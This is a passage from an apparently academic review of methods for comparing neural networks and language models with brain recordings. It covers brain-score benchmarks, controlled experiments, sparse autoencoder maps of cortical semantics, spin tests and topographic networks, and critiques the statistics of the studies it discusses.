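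Their main complaint is about experimental design. In what they call a prediction-based experiment, researchers show a network and an animal many images that differ in many ways at once, and give the network one score for all of them. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property and check whether the network and the animal react alike. The difference matters because shape and texture usually occur together in photographs. When researchers put an elephant's skin on a cat's outline, people still see a cat, whereas many networks classify the image by its texture. Suppose that texture and shape have a correlation of 0.9 in a set of photographs. A network that encodes only texture can then predict a neuron that responds only to shape with a correlation of 0.9, so a high score doesn't show that the network encodes shape.

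The network that classified photographs by a single added pixel, and still got a high RSA score, is an extreme case. Bowers and colleagues report, from then-unpublished work, that regression has the same weakness. They used recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing involved in recognising objects. Networks that relied on added pixels predicted these recordings far better when their input images contained those pixels. The pixels identify the object's category, and IT responses differ between categories.

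One of Brain-Score's datasets contains recordings from monkeys that saw 3,200 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used it for a controlled test. They fitted the regression as usual and tested it on 168 pairs of images, giving the network either the same image the monkey saw or the same object in the same pose on a different background. Changing the background cut the explained variance by more than half in the four networks they tried, so a score meant to measure object recognition depended heavily on the background.

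The background swap is good evidence against calling the prediction score a measure of object recognition, but weaker evidence against the networks. IT neurons may also respond to backgrounds, in which case even a perfect copy of a neuron would score lower after the swap. If the object accounts for 70 percent of the variance in a neuron's response and the background for 30 percent, the copy's response to the swapped image has a correlation of 0.7 with the neuron's original response, so the explained variance falls from 100 to 49 percent. The monkeys' own responses to the swapped images would show how large a drop to expect, and the dataset should contain them.

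### The replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the critique in 2023 with replies. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defend Brain-Score, which several of them helped to create. They object that the critics offer no better model. They argue that a theory of vision must be "image-computable", meaning that it can take any image as input. The hand-made stimuli of psychology experiments cover almost none of the possible images, and DiCarlo and colleagues doubt that separate models of separate effects would ever add up to a theory of vision. Bowers and colleagues reject the requirement of image-computability because it excludes older psychological models that explain many experiments but can't process a photograph.

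DiCarlo and colleagues had also started turning the critics' list of supposedly unexplained findings into benchmarks. On the first benchmark, some networks fell within the noise ceiling of the human data. Two other papers on the list tested networks without human data for comparison, and three measured things such as reaction times, which networks had no standard way to predict.

The two sides' main points are compatible. DiCarlo and colleagues claim that networks are the leading models of human object vision, and concede that none is perfect. The best available predictor can still work differently from the thing it predicts, as in the digital clock example. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value the networks' high capacity because it lets psychologists study human cognition as a whole as well as individual effects. But high capacity also makes it easier for a network to predict brain responses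 for the wrong reasons.

In another reply to Bowers and colleagues, Jelmer de Vries and other colour researchers answer more directly, with controlled experiments on the networks themselves. They adapted a matching task from pigeon research to test how a network divides colours into categories. A network trained to recognise objects had categories much like people's, while one trained to classify scenes did not. This comparison varied the training task, so it supports a causal claim that a brain score alone could not, namely that learning to recognise objects may produce human-like colour categories.

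### Different models with similar scores

Models with different organisations can predict brain activity about equally well, which suggests that a good score does not require the brain's organisation. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models using fMRI recordings of people looking at natural photographs. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks predicted the visual cortex about as well as transformers, and networks trained on images alone did about as well as networks trained to match images with captions. The choice of training images made the largest difference. Many models with clearly different representations had similarly high scores, and the researchers suggested that the usual methods may be too flexible.

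This flexibility is built into regression. Let $X$ hold one model's activations, and suppose that a second model's activations are $XA$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Whatever the first model predicts with weights $w$, the second can predict with weights $A^{-1}w$:

$$(XA)(A^{-1}w)=Xw$$

Without a penalty on the weights, both models get the same score, even if $A$ mixes all the units and stretches some directions a hundredfold. The stretching would change RSA and CKA scores. It also affects ridge regression scores to some extent, but rotation does not. An encoding score can therefore show that a layer contains certain information, but not how the layer arranges it or which steps produced it.

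Researchers can't check how often a high score leads them to the wrong model of the brain, because nobody knows the right one. In 2023 Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung avoided this problem by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They scored candidate networks against it using standard methods, including regression and CKA. The candidate with the right architecture should have scored highest, but how reliably the methods identified it varied a great deal and depended on unrelated factors such as the choice of test images. The scores were also a limited guide to broader features of the design. A real brain is a harder case, since no candidate has its architecture and the recordings are noisy.

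Models' rankings also depend on which brain data are used. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, Brain-Score had two benchmarks for V1, and models' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first, placing in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, placing outside the top 110. They also cite Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, who used new fMRI data to test the well-known claim that early layers match early visual areas best and late layers match later areas. Their data did not support this for familiar objects, and no layer matched well for unfamiliar objects.

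### Useful features or common dimensions

Dimensionality may partly explain why such different models do equally well. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks whose activity spreads over more dimensions predict the visual cortex better, whatever their size, depth or training. With more dimensions, the regression has more features to combine when fitting brain responses.

Antonello and Huth proposed in 2024 that language models predict brain activity because they discover features that are useful for many tasks, and that next-word prediction is only one good way to find such features. They compared representations from many kinds of language system, including translation and grammatical tagging. Representations that transferred well to other tasks also predicted brain activity well, so skill at predicting the next word was not the only possible explanation for a high brain score.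 Within a language model, the layers that were best at next-word prediction were not the best at predicting brain activity.

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner reached the more hopeful conclusion, from vision models, that brains and many kinds of network converge on a common core of image representations. They measured how consistently each dimension of a network's activity reappears in networks with other architectures and tasks. The dimensions that reappeared most consistently also best matched human fMRI responses. When they reduced a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions, its representational similarity to the brain hardly changed.

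In both accounts, the match comes from what good models have in common, so it is weak evidence about any one model's design. The accounts differ over whether good models share a specific set of dimensions, which would be convergence, or a rich set of features that a regression can combine to predict brain responses. The result with fewer than ten dimensions favours convergence, because so few dimensions give a regression little to combine. But a few directions with large variance can dominate such similarity scores, and similar photographs alone could produce common dimensions.

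### Recent evidence from language

If language models and brains shared a processing mechanism, one might expect early layers to match sensory areas, later layers to match higher areas, and context to improve predictions of brain activity. Yang, He and colleagues tested these expectations in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), using fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They held out whole runs for testing. Multilingual BERT predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages, so the correspondence is robust.

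The expected signs of a shared mechanism were mostly missing. For most pairs of layers, brain scores differed in only a few regions, although the representations changed steadily with depth. The regions' preferred layers formed no consistent order. Static word vectors from FastText scored as well as BERT's last layer or slightly better. Two popular explanations, prediction and compression, also failed to fit how brain scores varied across layers. Prediction was measured by surprisal, the negative log-probability the model gives to the actual word, and compression by the number of dimensions a layer's activity effectively occupies.

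BERT may have been at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues gave it only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average. Its last layer still predicted better than its context-free input layer, and explained unique variance in 46 of 416 regions, compared with none for the input layer. The scores were also so low that differences between layers are hard to detect. The highest correlation, averaged over a whole network of regions, was 0.038.

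*Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) used the same recordings to test ten saved versions of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, from one billion to about four trillion training tokens. Most people's language depends more on the left hemisphere, so a model that captures language processing should predict activity there better. This left-hemisphere advantage in prediction emerged abruptly at around ten billion tokens. At about the same point, the model began to write well-formed text and to prefer "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". It had learned to match brackets much earlier, and its world knowledge and reasoning developed later.

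Many abilities improve during the same stretch of training, so two curves with ten points each could line up by accident. The results in other languages make that less likely. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English, so its French and Chinese grammar developed later and more slowly, and so did the left-hemisphere advantage in its brain scores for French and Chinese listeners. The model therefore seems to learn something along with grammar that affects the brain score.

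This finding is compatible with FastText's success. Subtracting one hemisphere's score from the other's removes whatever predicts both equally well. If word meaning accounts for most of the score in both hemispheres, static vectors can do as well as BERT on average while grammar still determines the difference between hemispheres. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that syntax alone drives brain scores, citing an experiment in which changing a sentence's meaning affected the score more than changing its word order.

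Natural stories don't separate words from grammar well, so Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote sentences that do. They scanned 30 people who read 108 sentences in six groups. Sentences in a group had many words in common, and some pairs differed mainly in who did what to whom. For example, the cameraman and the director can trade places in "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, transformers matched the language network about as well as averages of static word vectors did. The 918 pairs within groups gave a different picture:

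| Representation of the sentence | RSA score |
|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | −0.204 |
| Transformers (mean of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 |

A negative score means that a model tends to rate sentences as more similar when the brain responses to them differ more. Averaged word vectors are bound to have trouble with sentences that differ only by a swap of two words, because the swap leaves the average unchanged. Transformers did better but still rated these sentences as too similar.

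These figures describe only the angles between whole-sentence vectors, and a transformer represents more than those angles show. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method. The best model in the table also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. Transformers therefore have the information about roles, but it has too little influence on their sentence vectors, though a regression might still have found it. The comparison with the brain is also complicated by the fact that people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain responses to these pairs, so the fMRI geometry is not simply a record of what people take the sentences to mean.

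Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove the correspondence between language models and brain recordings. They continued training BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to predict words while making their activations useless for predicting fMRI recordings of people reading the same text. To do this, they attached a component that learned to predict the recordings, but reversed its training signal before it reached the rest of the model, which pushed the model to discard any information that helped the prediction. Control models went through the same procedure with the recordings in scrambled order.

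Across more than 200 language datasets, the control models had the higher score more often. The overall difference was significant, but the averaged differences within areas such as syntax or semantics were not, and the results for GPT-2 were weaker. Merlin and Toneva take this as evidence that brain correspondence is necessary for linguistic competence.

A simpler explanation is that brain responses to a text vary with its words, meaning and grammar, so removing what predicts them should harm performance on tests of these properties. Scrambled recordings don't correspond to the text, so there is little for the training to remove. A better control would target a noisy signal computed from the text, such as a random mixture of word-vector values. If removing what predicts that signal harmed performance as much, the effect would not depend on the brain.

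Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings better, and these outperformed the controls. But the controls differed from the improved models in two ways, since they had both scrambled recordings and a reversed training signal. Rahbar used the same training goal for real and shuffled recordings and found no significant difference in grammar.

### Stricter tests

Two systems that process images or sounds in the same way should also ignore the same differences. Stimuli that differ physically but seem identical to an observer are called metamers. In 2023 Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues generated metamers for artificial networks by adjusting a stimulus until a chosen layer responded to it as it did to a natural image or sound. People often couldn't recognise metamers from the late layers, although the network treated them like the originals. Other networks often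 failed to recognise them too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks do not. Standard brain benchmarks had not revealed this mismatch, since a model's score on them did not indicate how recognisable its metamers would be.

Metamers satisfy both sides in the vision debate because they allow a controlled experiment and work only with models that can process images or sounds. They are harder to make for text because words can't change in small steps.

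In 2025 Feather and colleagues proposed a NeuroAI Turing Test as the missing criterion for "brain-like". Alan Turing's original test judged machines only by their behaviour. In the new test, a model's behaviour and internal representations must both match the biological data as closely as the measurements allow. The standard is demanding, but it depends on a sound measure and good recordings. GPT2-XL's near-perfect scores, for example, depended on shuffled splits. Noisy recordings also make a match easier, because they lower the ceiling a model has to reach.

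Jia turned the distinction between kinds of evidence into a procedure called L-PACT, which has four levels:

1. *Prediction.* The model's features must predict held-out recordings better than simple predictors do, and better than the strongest of several severe controls.
2. *Relations.* The pattern of the model's matches across brain sites must resemble the pattern of matches among the sites themselves.
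3. *Dependence on a mechanism.* Removing one ingredient of the features, such as information about sentence structure, must harm the prediction of the corresponding brain responses more than the prediction of others.
4. *Reliability.* The score must be high relative to the agreement between one brain measurement and another.

A result gets a 1 or a 0 at each level ($g_1$ to $g_4$), and also for surviving severe controls ($c$) and for replication across people and recording sessions ($\rho$). The verdict is the product:

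$$G=g_1\,g_2\,g_3\,g_4\,c\,\rho$$

A single failure makes it zero. All 146 final results failed, and Jia classified every one of them as explained by controls.

A test that nothing passes might be broken, so Jia ran positive controls. A simulation with an implanted signal passed all four levels. The most informative control replaced the model with brain data from the Brain Treebank, a set of recordings from electrodes inside the skull. One recording run served as the "model" for another and passed the relations test on all nine measures.

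That success doesn't apply to most of the negative results, because 134 of the 146 come from a different dataset, MEG-MASC, which contains magnetic recordings from outside the skull. In a third dataset, brains used as models of other people's brains failed on all nine measures. The six language models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results had a positive correlation even before any control, so in most cases there was no match to explain away. The third level added no independent evidence, because all 4,320 of its results failed automatically when no model passed the first level.

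Some of the severe controls also keep much of the information they are supposed to remove. One shuffles the labels of a model's layers, so the features still come from the same model processing the same text. If layers predict the brain about equally well, as Yang and colleagues found, the correctly labelled features are unlikely to do better than the shuffled ones. Jia limits the conclusion to these models, recordings and controls. A fairer test would use larger models, and recordings on which one brain can pass the test as a model of another.

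## Matching model features to places on the cortex

An encoding model usually scores a whole layer at once, which doesn't show what in the layer predicts a voxel. To find out, several research groups have replaced the layer's activations with sparse autoencoder features and looked at which features predict which voxels. This produces a map of the cortex coloured by kinds of meaning. Neuroscientists were already making such maps before large language models existed.

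### The semantic atlas

The best-known map comes from Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*. Seven people listened to more than two hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers described each word by 985 numbers, based on how often it occurs near each of 985 common words in a large body of text. For each voxel, they fitted a regression to predict the fMRI signal from these numbers and tested it on a held-out story. The regression can also predict the voxel's response to any single word from that word's numbers, so the words with the highest predicted responses describe what the voxel responds to.

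To draw the map, the researchers ran a principal component analysis on the weights of all the voxels and used the first three components to set the amounts of red, green and blue in each voxel's colour, so voxels of similar colour respond to similar words. The main contrast was between words about people and social life and words about physical properties and places. *Linking Neural and Symbolic Representation and Processing of Conceptual Structures* counts 77 areas in the left hemisphere of the resulting atlas and 63 in the right, and notes that most of the atlas's 12 semantic domains appear in several areas.

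These numbers are static word vectors computed from word counts, so orderly cortical maps can emerge without an artificial neural network.

### Replacing activations with features

Suppose that a regression on a layer's activations $x$ predicts a voxel as $u\cdot x+c$. If the autoencoder's copy, $\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b$, takes the place of $x$, this becomes

$$u\cdot x+c\;\approx\;\sum_i (u\cdot d_i)\,f_i+(u\cdot b+c)$$

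A regression on the features can therefore copy the original one by giving feature $i$ the weight $u\cdot d_i$. It loses only what the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If the features predict the brain as well as the activations do, the autoencoder is a good one, but the brain needn't use the same features. The benefit lies in the labels. A large weight on unit 712 means little to anyone, while a large weight on a feature for descriptions of places suggests what the voxel responds to. (Sun and colleagues' cortical predictions use groups of features in the same way.)

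The labels are less certain than they look. There are usually far more features than measurements, so many sets of weights fit the data about equally well. If two features fire on nearly the same sentences, which one gets the larger weight depends on the penalty used in the fit.

### Five kinds of meaning in five regions

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used features from GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B to predict public brain recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. They held back whole stories to test the predictions. GPT-4 classified each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical (based on word form), predictive or other, using the text that activated it most.

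Scores peaked around layer 24 of GPT-2 XL. All of that layer's features together predicted activity in the language network with an average correlation of 0.304. The semantic features alone reached 0.285, or 94 percent of that, while a random set of equally many features reached 0.198, or 65 percent, and the non-semantic features alone reached 0.189. The semantic features therefore predict better than a random set, but it is fairer to compare their 94 percent with 65 percent than with zero. Word rate or position in the story could also account for some of what all these sets predict, since the regression contained only model features.

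The border between semantic and syntactic features is also blurred. One example feature for concrete things fires on "dog", "house", "car", "table" and "tree", which are all nouns. One example social feature fires on "believed", "wanted", "thought", "decided" and "agreed", which are all past-tense verbs.

Guo and colleagues compared five types of meaning (concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and space) with five brain regions (posterior temporal, anterior temporal, inferior frontal and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and the angular gyrus) in a table of 25 cells. Before looking at the results, they marked ten cells, two for each type of meaning, where earlier brain studies led them to expect a strong match. The Spearman correlation between these marks and the observed scores was 0.72. This means that, with the 25 scores ranked from lowest to highest, the marked cells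 had an average rank of about 19, compared with 13 expected by chance and 20.5 for a perfect result.

Seven cells were significant on their own, and six of these were marked. (The paper's text lists eight marked cells as significant, but its statistics use six.) If the seven had fallen at random, the probability of hitting at least six marked cells would be

$$\frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{15}{1}+\binom{10}{7}}{\binom{25}{7}}=\frac{3{,}270}{480{,}700}\approx0.007$$

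Guo and colleagues required each of the ten marks to have support from at least two of three research programmes: the semantic atlas, a meta-analysis of 120 brain-imaging studies by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues, and a comparison of listening and reading. Two marks don't meet this requirement. For events in inferior frontal cortex, they list only the atlas. For space in posterior temporal cortex, the passage they cite from the meta-analysis is about the angular gyrus and parietal cortex. Dropping both marks removes one of the six hits and raises the probability to 0.017, so the result doesn't depend on them.

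Some regions are also easier to predict than others, regardless of the type of meaning. Posterior temporal cortex had the highest scores overall and three marks, while dorsomedial prefrontal cortex had the lowest scores and one mark. If every type had followed this overall order of regions, the correlation with the marks would have been 0.23. The actual correlation was 0.72, so most of the agreement depends on the type of meaning.

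A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the 25 cells as independent draws. Posterior temporal cortex and the angular gyrus are next to each other, and both have marks for concrete things and for space. If the signal or the tuning extends across their border, the calculation counts one fact about the brain as two successes. Guo and colleagues tested the correlation by shuffling the labels of the types and regions, but this doesn't account for which regions are neighbours.

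### Smooth maps and the spin test

Cortical maps are smooth, so they contain far fewer independent values than points, and two unrelated maps can easily correlate by chance. With $n$ independent points, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. This would be 0.006 if all 32,000 points in a standard map of one hemisphere were independent, but 0.2 if the map were so smooth that it behaved like 26 independent patches. A correlation of 0.16 would be 29 standard deviations above zero with 32,000 independent points, but less than one with 26.

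Aaron Alexander-Bloch and colleagues introduced the usual remedy, the spin test, in 2018. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* describes the steps. The researcher projects one map onto a sphere, rotates it by a random angle, projects it back and correlates it with the other, unrotated map. After 1,000 rotations, the p-value is the share that gave a higher correlation than the original alignment. As *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* explains, rotation preserves a map's values and smoothness but breaks their tie to location, much as a circular shift does with timing. The medial wall, where the hemispheres meet and there is no cortex, also moves, so researchers have to fill the hole it leaves with values from nearby.

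Other methods don't need a sphere. BrainSMASH generates random maps with the same smoothness as the original. *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* uses Moran spectral randomisation for the cerebellum and structures below the cortex, which builds similar random maps from the distances between voxels. The SPICE test needs two maps from each person, and compares how well one person's two maps match with how well maps from different people match. In 2021 Ross Markello and Bratislav Misic compared null models on simulated maps and found that the ones ignoring smoothness gave too many false positives.

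Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, think that the usual tests are too strict. They compared the average thickness of the cortex with the average depth of its folds in 900 people. These are their results for the left hemisphere:

| Resolution | Correlation | Spin test | BrainSMASH |
|---|---|---|---|
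| 32,000 points | 0.163 | p = 0.026 | p = 0.048 |
| 180 parcels | 0.127 | p = 0.213 | p = 0.230 |

Wang and colleagues' own method, which resamples people instead of moving maps, found a significant correlation at both resolutions. They regard an average map as a fixed fact about a population, so they treat a correlation between two such maps as real even if two unrelated smooth maps would often correlate too. In simulations like Markello and Misic's, the same correlation counts as a false positive.

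The disagreement is over what to test. Resampling people tests whether the correlation in the population is exactly zero, while a spin test checks whether it is larger than smoothness alone would produce. Almost any two smooth maps are correlated to some degree, so a claim that features follow the known layout of meaning in the cortex needs a spin test. For the table of 25 cells, that would mean rotating each type's map and recalculating the averages for the five regions. Guo and colleagues would first have to fit their regressions across the whole cortex, because they used only voxels in the language network.

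### A few features per voxel

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, began by predicting the responses of single voxels. Eight people heard 200 varied sentences three times each in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than the usual 3-tesla scanner. The features came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the layer in which Li and colleagues found their lobes. For each voxel, the researchers used a lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero, to select about 18 features on average, and then a ridge regression to fit their weights. The ridge regression always included the sentence's average surprisal, a measure of processing difficulty, so the features had to improve on the prediction from surprisal alone.

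Earlier work on the same recordings had found two main patterns across voxels, one for how hard a sentence is to process and one for how abstract its meaning is. The new method recovered both. In voxels that responded to difficult sentences, features did not predict responses significantly better than surprisal alone. In voxels that responded more to abstract sentences, features improved predictions a lot, and the same few features mattered in most voxels. A feature for emotions raised the predicted response in 144 of 160 voxels, and a feature for scenery lowered it in 156. Because the recordings were the same, this agreement is a check that the method works rather than a replication.

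Lepori and colleagues also repeated the selection on two separate halves of the sentences. For the abstract and concrete voxels as groups, the two halves gave similar frequencies for each feature. For a single voxel, the two lists of 18 features had only six or seven in common, an overlap of 0.24 for abstract voxels and 0.19 for concrete ones, where 1 means identical lists. The colours are therefore fairly reliable for a whole group of voxels but not for any one voxel.

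Some features also have less to do with meaning than a semantic map would suggest. One of the two selected most often in the language network fires only on a sentence's first token. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over the tokens in a sentence, so this feature's average is smaller for sentences with more tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the average mainly reflects how many words were rare enough for the model to split into several tokens.

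The new finding came from 160 voxels that responded reliably to sentences but followed neither of the two known patterns. A group of 32 of these voxels shared ten features with the same signs, including features for relationships and emotions, for people involved in events, and for words like "his" and "their". Lepori and colleagues then tried these ten features on 1,490 more voxels, regardless of location, and predicted 275 well. In five of the eight people, 178 well-predicted voxels matched at least seven of the ten signs. The left temporoparietal junction, an area associated with thinking about other people's minds, contained 80 percent of these voxels, compared with 23 percent of the 86 well-predicted voxels that matched fewer signs.

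This is good evidence because the search did not use location. If the signs were random, only 17 percent of voxels would match seven or more, but about two thirds did. However, neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so the sample is effectively five people rather than 178 voxels. The other three people had hardly any matching voxels. None of the eight did the separate task that would have located their own region for reasoning about minds.

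### Main or idiosyncratic features

Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the match with the brain depends on the main variation in the model's activations or on its idiosyncrasies. They used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns its features in five nested groups. The first 128 features must roughly reconstruct the activations by themselves, and each later group adds detail. These 128 make up 0.4 percent of the dictionary, but the regressions selected them far more often than their number would suggest. The 128 features also predicted activity in the language network better than the other 30,000 or so combined. This suggests that the match depends mainly on general features. The same preference appeared in separate recordings of people listening to stories.

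The comparison favours features that fire often, however. Suppose that a voxel's response rises by one standard deviation of its other variation whenever a feature fires. If the feature fires on a share $p$ of the sentences, it accounts for

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p(1-p)}$$

of the voxel's variance. That is 20 percent for a feature that fires on half the sentences, but 1 percent for one that fires on two of the 200. A voxel could respond just as strongly to a rare feature without much effect on the score. Lepori and colleagues showed that a lack of active features in the later groups doesn't explain the result, but being active somewhere isn't the same as firing often. They also concede that voxels may suit general features better than single neurons would, because each voxel pools so many of them.

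The study gives only limited support to a map of meanings within the language network. Surprisal did relatively well in frontal regions and features added more in temporal ones, a difference that also appeared in two other datasets. But features selected for a voxel in one region predicted voxels in other regions almost as well (0.50) as voxels in the same region (0.51). This doesn't quite contradict the findings of Guo and colleagues, who compared the strength of different types of feature. Two of their five regions, the angular gyrus and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, were also not among the five that Lepori and colleagues compared.

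*Back to the Feature* (Kleinman and Goldstein, 2026) reports a sharper division, using recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to a story. Different subsets of features predicted activity in a temporal and a frontal area, and different subsets predicted activity before and after the start of a word. Like Lepori and colleagues, Kleinman and Goldstein selected features with lasso, which can return different lists for two voxels, or for the same voxel on different sentences, even when the tuning is the same. Using the features selected for one area to predict the other could rule this out.

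### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about it in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average activity doesn't change after a manipulation. If researchers group these neurons by their activity before the manipulation, the quiet ones may seem to become more active and the active ones less active. Noise alone would produce this, since a neuron that happens to be quiet in one measurement will probably be more active in the next.

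Feature dictionaries make the mistake easy, because they offer so many candidates. If none of $M$ features is related to a voxel, the best of them will still have a correlation of up to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

on average over $n$ stimuli. With 32,000 features and 200 sentences, that is 0.32. Lepori and colleagues avoided the problem in their main scores by selecting features on one part of the sentences and testing them on the rest. They were less strict when they tested one voxel's features on another voxel, because they had selected those features on all 200 sentences. Voxels in the same brain share some noise, which may be part of the reason that features transferred better within people (0.61) than between them (0.49).

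Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained autoencoders on every layer of six image models. They matched each voxel in the visual cortex of eight people with the feature that responded most similarly to the same photographs. They used the same data to choose the features and score the matches. The similarity, which amounts to a correlation, was 0.24 for the average voxel and 0.76 for the best.

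The circularity has little effect on these results. The five transformers among the models had some 740,000 features, but each person saw up to 9,000 images not shown to the others, so the formula gives only about 0.05. With 200 stimuli it would have given 0.37, more than the average that Mao and colleagues found. Their results therefore reflect a real relationship, though not necessarily a deep one. Features matched to the fusiform face area responded to pictures of faces, but a simple label for whether a photograph contains a face should also correlate with that area. The features' advantage over such labels would be more informative than the raw similarity.

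A good general check is to repeat the whole search on deliberately misaligned data. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared its matched features with circularly shifted copies, and the true timing gave a better match than any of about 12,000 shifts.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a broader kind of circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a discovery. He estimates that it has affected more than 3,000 studies in his field over a decade, and recommends building the known facts into a benchmark that any new finding has to beat. Guo and colleagues used ratings of words for concreteness, emotion and sociability as a benchmark, and these matched their ten marks much less well (0.31 against 0.72). But the ratings didn't cover space or events, two of the five types. The 985 word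 counts behind the semantic atlas would be a harder benchmark, especially as the atlas supplied much of the prediction.

### Where the layout comes from

All of these maps show locations in the brain, so they depend on the positions of the voxels but not on how the features in a dictionary are numbered. The people-related voxels near the temporoparietal junction show where the brain carries information about people that is also present in Gemma. They don't show that this information has a corresponding location in Gemma, just as the semantic atlas doesn't show that a table of word counts has a spatial layout.

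Researchers could test whether features that predict neighbouring voxels also have similar directions in the model. This would relate the model's geometry to distances in the cortex, which none of these maps does. The test would still provide little evidence about the code-and-mathematics lobe as long as participants listen only to stories.

Zhang and colleagues instead built the brain's divisions into models that process video, sound and text. They divided the sitcom *Friends* into eight-second windows, labelled each with whichever of seven cortical networks was most active in the viewers, and had another model write questions about each window. They then added seven small modules to each model and trained each module on one network's questions. After further training on other benchmarks, these modules beat random modules of the same size in 14 of 15 comparisons, by 3.3 percentage points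 on average. The division into seven came from a brain atlas, so its presence in the model is not a finding. The gain also doesn't show that the division is a good one, because the random modules had not received the first round of training. A fairer comparison would train the other modules on the same questions with the network labels shuffled.

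## Models trained to have a spatial layout

A standard language model has no spatial layout, but researchers can add one. They give each unit a fixed place on a simulated sheet of cortex, then train the network in a way that either rewards neighbouring units for responding similarly or penalises long connections. They can then compare the model with the cortex by location as well as by response. It is hard to tell which features of the resulting map came from training and which the designers built in.

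### From self-organising maps to a spatial loss

The idea goes back to the self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982. Its units sit on a grid, and each has a list of weights as long as the input. For every input $x$, the algorithm finds the unit $c$ that matches it best and moves the weights of all units towards $x$:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j+\epsilon\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p_j-p_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(x-w_j)$$

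Here $p_j$ is unit $j$'s position on the grid and $\epsilon$ is the winner's learning rate. If $\sigma$ is 2.5 grid steps, a unit five steps from the winner learns at 14 percent of the winner's rate, and a unit ten steps away hardly learns. Neighbours therefore end up with similar weights whatever the inputs are.

A self-organising map has only one layer and can't recognise objects in photographs. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024), instead added a spatial loss to the training of a deep network, which they call the TDANN (topographic deep artificial neural network). For each pair of units in a neighbourhood, they compute the correlation $r$ between the two units' responses and a closeness $D=1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the distance between them on the sheet. The total loss is

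$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\bigl[1-\mathrm{corr}(r_k,D_k)\bigr]$$

with one spatial term for each layer $k$ and a weight $\alpha_k$ that sets how much layout counts.

Suppose three units, A, B and C, are spaced one step apart in a row. Their closeness is 1/2 for A–B and B–C, and 1/3 for A–C. If the neighbours correlate at 0.6 and the outer pair at 0.2, the correlations follow closeness perfectly, so the spatial loss is 0. If the neighbours correlate at 0.2 and the outer pair at 0.6, the loss is 2, its maximum. Correlations of 0.06 for the neighbours and 0.02 for the outer pair would also give a loss of 0. The loss requires neighbours to be more alike than distant units, but does not specify how alike they are or what they respond to.

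The loss encourages smooth maps and clusters in these models, so finding them is expected. Evidence about the brain has to come from outcomes the loss does not specify, such as which categories form clusters, the size and spacing of the clusters, and whether the layout changes what the network learns.

### Pinwheels

The TDANN is a convolutional network trained on photographs. Its training was self-supervised, which here means that it learned to give similar responses to two altered copies of the same picture. Margalit and colleagues compared one of its earlier layers with V1 in macaques. The ranges in the table cover networks trained from different random starts:

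| | Sharply tuned to an angle | Smoothness of the map | Pinwheels per squared column spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 45% | 0.68 | about 3.1 |
| TDANN | 20–31% | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Same network without the spatial loss | 35–50% | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Self-organising map with hand-made inputs | none | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 |

The TDANN is the only model here with both tuned units and a realistically smooth map, though its spatial loss reduced the share of tuned units.

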